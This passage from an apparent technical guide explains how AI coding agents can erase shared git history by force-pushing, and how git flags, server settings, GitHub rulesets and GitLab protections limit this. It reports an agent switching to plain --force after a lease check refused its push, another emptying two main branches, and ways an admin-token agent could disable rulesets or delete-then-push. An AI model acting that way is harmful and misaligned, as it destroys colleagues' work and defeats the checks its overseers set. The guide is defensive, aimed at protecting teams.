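The agent hasn't fetched D. It rebases its older copy of `harbours` onto E to pick up the changes from `main`, which replaces C with a copy, C'. A plain push now fails, because git accepts only a fast-forward, an update whose new commit has the old one in its history. The agent runs `git push --force`, and the server's history becomes:

```
A --- B --- E            main
       \     \
        \     C'         harbours
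         \
          C --- D        (on no branch)
```

C' makes the same change as C, so the branch has lost only Marek's work. One line of the output records this:

```
 + d7203fe...f19c4a8 harbours -> harbours (forced update)
```

The plus sign marks a forced update, `d7203fe` is D, and `f19c4a8` is C'.

Marek and anyone else who fetched between the two pushes still have D in their clones. The server keeps it until garbage collection, but Ines's machine never had it, so she can't recover it from her reflog.

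Marek could now drop D from his own branch while trying to catch up. `git reset --hard origin/harbours` moves his branch to C'. `git pull --rebase` does the same, though less obviously. Because D used to be on the server's branch, git treats it as deliberately removed and leaves it out. After either command, D is reachable only through his reflog.

### Flags that check before forcing

`--force-with-lease` replaces the server's branch only if it is still where the agent last saw it. Git compares the server's `harbours` with `origin/harbours`, the local record from the last fetch. Here the record is C and the server has D, so the push fails:

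```
$ git push --force-with-lease
 ! [rejected]        harbours -> harbours (stale info)
```

Atlassian's *Git’s push --force* demonstrates the flag with a similar pair of colleagues and calls it `--force` "with the seatbelt on".

A fetch defeats the comparison, because it updates the record without changing the agent's branch. Many editors fetch in the background every few minutes. An agent might also fetch after the failed push and try again:

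```
$ git fetch
   c5e91ab..d7203fe  harbours   -> origin/harbours
$ git push --force-with-lease
 + d7203fe...f19c4a8 harbours -> harbours (forced update)
```

Once a fetch adds commit D to the local record of the remote branch, that record matches the server, so `git push --force-with-lease` lets the agent remove D. Git's manual page for `push` warns that the flag "interacts very badly" with background fetches. adamj.eu calls the flag's protection weak because someone can fetch a commit without looking at it.

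`--force-if-includes` adds a second check. Git searches the reflog of the local `harbours` for a position whose history includes the commit in `origin/harbours`. The agent's branch has been at B, C and C', and none of these includes D:

```
$ git push --force-with-lease --force-if-includes
 ! [rejected]        harbours -> harbours (remote ref updated since checkout)
```

The agent should now start again from the newer branch. If its worktree has no other commits or edits, it can run `git reset --keep origin/harbours` and then `git rebase origin/main`, which copies both C and D onto E. The same push then succeeds and keeps Marek's harbour.

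The second check also misses the case where the agent pulls D and then resets to its earlier version. D is in the reflog, so the push goes through. The flag also does nothing without `--force-with-lease`. Setting `push.useForceIfIncludes` to true adds the flag whenever someone uses the plain form of the lease.

A stricter option is to state the expected commit, as in `--force-with-lease=harbours:c5e91ab`. Git then compares the server's branch with that commit, even if something has fetched in the meantime. According to the manual, this is the only form of the flag that is no longer experimental. The agent has to note the commit before it rebases.

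All these checks work only if the agent uses them. Plain `--force` turns them off, and the Karakun agent switched to it as soon as the lease check failed.

### Git's own server settings

A server can refuse a push regardless of the flags the agent adds. It compares the branch's old commit with the proposed new one, so the check also applies to pushes from scripts and to commands like `git push origin +harbours`, which forces a push without the word "force". `--no-verify` doesn't bypass this check, because it skips only the hook on the agent's machine.

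Someone who runs their own git server can set two options in the server's copy of the repository:

```
$ git config receive.denyNonFastForwards true
$ git config receive.denyDeletes true
```

The first makes the server reject any push that would remove commits from a branch. The agent's force-push would end like this:

```
remote: error: denying non-fast-forward refs/heads/harbours (you should pull first)
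 ! [remote rejected] harbours -> harbours (non-fast-forward)
```

"Remote rejected" means the server refused the push. Plain "rejected", as in the earlier examples, means git on the agent's machine stopped the push before sending it.

The second option, `receive.denyDeletes`, blocks a workaround for the first. Git allows deletions and new branches by default, so an agent could run `git push origin --delete harbours` and then an ordinary `git push origin harbours`, with the same result as a force-push. *Introduce receive.denyDeletes* (Krüger, 2008) gives this as one reason for adding the setting.

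Both options are off by default. The exception, according to Git's documentation, is that a repository created with `git init --shared` refuses force-pushes from the start. Once enabled, the options apply to every branch and user, and only someone who can change the server's configuration can turn them off. A team that wants different rules for different branches can write an `update` hook, a script that the server runs for each branch in a push.

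### Protected branches and rulesets on GitHub

GitHub's customers can't edit the server's git configuration, so GitHub offers its own rules. The older kind, the branch protection rule, blocks force-pushes and deletion by default on every branch that matches its pattern, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. Branches that match no rule don't have this protection, including `main` in a new repository unless the organisation has set rules for all its repositories.

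By default, the restrictions don't apply to administrators or to custom roles with permission to bypass them. GitHub identifies who is pushing only by the key or token used, and an agent running in Ines's terminal normally uses hers. Because she maintains the tide program and is its administrator, the rule that stops Marek's force-push may let her agent's through. Kaschimer (2026) notes in *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets* that in most small and medium teams the administrator is also a developer. Turning on the setting "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" removes the exemption.

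A ruleset, the newer kind of protection, applies to everyone except the roles, teams and apps on its bypass list, so even administrators have to follow it unless someone adds them. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* states that a new ruleset has "Block force pushes" and "Restrict deletions" selected. But GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* explains that the enforcement status starts as "Disabled", so whoever creates the ruleset has to change it to "Active". They also have to choose which branches it covers.

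Administrators can still edit or delete a ruleset, so an agent with an administrator's access token could turn the rule off through GitHub's API before pushing. That takes a deliberate extra step, whereas under the older rules an administrator's ordinary `--force` may work. An SSH key, which many people use for pushing, gives no access to these settings.

GitHub Free offers both kinds of rule only in public repositories. Ines needs a paid plan to use either one if she keeps the tide program private.

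### Protected branches on GitLab

On every plan, GitLab automatically protects a new project's default branch. GitLab's *Default branch* explains that under the standard setting, maintainers can push to that branch, developers can't, and no one can force-push. Since version 16.0, administrators of a GitLab installation have also needed the branch's push permission to push to it.

When GitLab blocks force-pushes to `main`, a maintainer's agent can't override the block by adding a flag. But according to GitLab's *Protected branches*, maintainers and owners can by default unprotect a branch, allow force-pushes to it, or delete it through the website or API. Projects on the paid Premium and Ultimate plans can restrict who may unprotect a branch.

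GitLab and GitHub combine overlapping rules in opposite ways. If several GitHub rulesets cover a branch, the strictest version of each rule applies, according to GitHub's *About rulesets*. On GitLab, the most permissive rule usually applies. GitLab's *Protection rules and permissions* gives the example of a company-wide rule that forbids force-pushes to `main`. A project maintainer can override it for that project by adding a rule that allows force-pushes.

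| Server rule | Default in a new repository | Who is exempt by default | If several rules match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git's `receive` settings | off, except that shared repositories block force-pushes | no one | one setting covers all branches |
| GitHub branch protection | no rule | administrators and roles with bypass permission | only one of these rules applies |
| GitHub ruleset | no ruleset | only those on the bypass list | strictest |
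| GitLab protected branch | default branch protected | no one | usually most permissive |

### Giving the agent its own credentials

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent no way to push. It commits on its own branch, and Ines reviews the commits and pushes them herself. The agent has to run without access to her SSH key or saved login, for example in a container that has neither. If she only tells it not to push, it can still use those credentials.

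If the agent has to push, it can use a separate account with permission to write but not to administer. GitHub's exemption for administrators then doesn't apply to it. Ines can also identify the agent's pushes in the server's records and revoke its access without changing her own. The account can still force-push to any unprotected branch, including `harbours`.

In a repository that belongs to an organisation, two rulesets can confine the agent to branches whose names begin with `agent/`:

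1. The first covers every branch except those matching `agent/*`. It uses "Restrict updates", which lets only those on the bypass list push, and its bypass list names the team of human developers.
2. The second covers `main`, blocks force-pushes and deletion, and has an empty bypass list.

The rule that restricts pushes to `main` and the rule that blocks force-pushes have to be in separate rulesets, because a bypass applies to a whole ruleset. If they were together, the developers who may push to `main` could also force-push to it, as could any agent using their credentials. The bypass list should name a team instead of the "write" role, because the agent's account has that role too.

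A hosted agent can have built-in limits on what it pushes. GitHub's coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, can push to only one branch per task. This is normally a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/`, but if someone mentions `@copilot` on an existing pull request, the agent can push to that pull request's branch. GitHub says the agent can't run `git push` or other git commands directly and can perform only "simple push operations". That suggests it can't rewrite a branch's history, though GitHub doesn't mention force-pushes in that description.

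The agent also has to follow the repository's branch protections and required checks. Neither the agent nor the person who requested the work can approve its pull request, and the agent can't merge it. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the agent runs in a sandbox on GitHub's machines, which keeps it away from the uncommitted files on Ines's computer. This setup exposes little shared history, but if Ines calls the agent on a pull request that Marek is still working on, the agent and Marek will both be adding commits to the same branch.

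### Restoring an overwritten branch

Marek's clone is the best source for D. Before he pulls or resets anything, he pushes the commit to the server under a new name:

```
$ git push origin d7203fe:refs/heads/harbours-before
```

This only adds a branch, so it can't make matters worse. Ines can then copy D onto the rebased version. With `harbours` checked out and level with the server, she runs:

```
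$ git fetch
$ git cherry-pick d7203fe
$ git push
```

`git cherry-pick` applies a commit's change to the current branch as a new commit. The server's `harbours` now contains A, B, E, C' and a copy of D, and nobody had to force anything. If the team would rather have the old history back, Ines can put it there with a checked force-push:

```
$ git push --force-with-lease=harbours:f19c4a8 origin d7203fe:harbours
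```

Naming C' as the expected commit makes the push fail if somebody has added work since the accident. Before pushing, the team needs to save any commits it wants from the new version on a separate branch.

If nobody has a clone with D, the server may still have it. Ines first needs its hash. The agent's session record may contain the line that git printed after the push, which shows the old commit's hash on the left. The repository's activity page on GitHub also lists pushes, force-pushes and deleted branches, with the account responsible and the commits before and after. If the branch had an open pull request, the force-push also appears in the pull request's timeline.

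With the full hash, she can ask GitHub to create a branch at that commit. The command below uses `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, and the organisation name is invented:

```
$ gh api repos/tidewater/tides/git/refs \
    -f ref=refs/heads/harbours-before -f sha=FULL_HASH_OF_D
```

This works only while GitHub still has the commit, so she should do it promptly. On a team's own server, an administrator can run `git branch harbours-before d7203fe` inside the repository. The server's reflog may not contain the hash, because bare repositories (the usual kind on a server, with no working tree) don't keep a reflog unless somebody has turned on `core.logAllRefUpdates`.

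### Work that the rules leave exposed

Protecting `main` wouldn't have saved D, because Marek pushed it to a feature branch. GitLab's automatic protection covers only the default branch, and a GitHub rule for `main` covers only `main`. A team that shares other branches has to choose a branch name pattern that matches those too.

A rule against force-pushes also doesn't stop an ordinary push that deletes files. At Karakun, the agent emptied two `main` branches by adding commits, and none of the settings described so far would stop someone with push access from doing that. Requiring a pull request would have blocked the direct pushes. However, GitHub doesn't require approval for a pull request unless the team turns that on, so an agent with a developer's credentials could open and merge one alone. A required status check, such as a successful build, would add an obstacle that doesn't depend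 on a reviewer, and one of the emptied versions at Karakun did fail to build.

A repository with a single user has fewer safeguards. Ines would be the administrator, nobody else would have a clone, and she couldn't protect branches in a private repository on a free GitHub account. She could keep a second clone in a folder or on a machine the agent can't reach and run `git fetch` there every night. After a force-push, that clone's reflog would still record where the server's branches were at the previous fetch.

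None of this protects uncommitted work, which never reaches the server.

### Force-pushes on personal branches

Many developers routinely rebase their own branches to bring them up to date with `main`, correct a commit after a review, or combine small commits into fewer that a colleague can follow. Each of these changes needs a force-push if they have already pushed the branch, so blocking force-pushes everywhere would interfere with ordinary work. Git's manual accepts force-pushing an amended commit, provided that nobody has fetched the old version and started building on it.

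A complete ban could also put commits at greater risk. Someone who can't tidy a branch after pushing it has a reason to keep the commits on their own machine until the work is finished. If an agent then damages the local repository, as in buildersitch's case, the server has no copy of those commits.

The argument for banning force-pushes on every branch is that much of the tidying people use them for is optional. GitHub can combine a pull request's commits into one when it merges them, and merging `main` into a branch brings the branch up to date without replacing existing commits. A team that works this way loses little from the ban.

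Most teams can instead block force-pushes on shared branches and exempt personal ones by name. On GitHub, where the strictest matching rule applies, the ruleset can cover all branches and exclude patterns such as `ines/*` and `agent/*`. On GitLab, a rule for `*` can forbid force-pushes while a rule for `wip-*` (work in progress) allows them. GitLab's *Allow to force push option for protected branches* includes a request for this kind of exemption. GitLab also applies the most permissive push permission, so if the `*` rule lets developers push, they can push to `main` even if a separate rule for `main` forbids it.

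The exemption is safe only if each personal branch has one writer. Marek lost commit D from the server because he and the agent both pushed to `harbours`. If he had pushed it to `marek/fourth-harbour` and opened a pull request into `harbours`, the agent's force-push would not have changed his branch.
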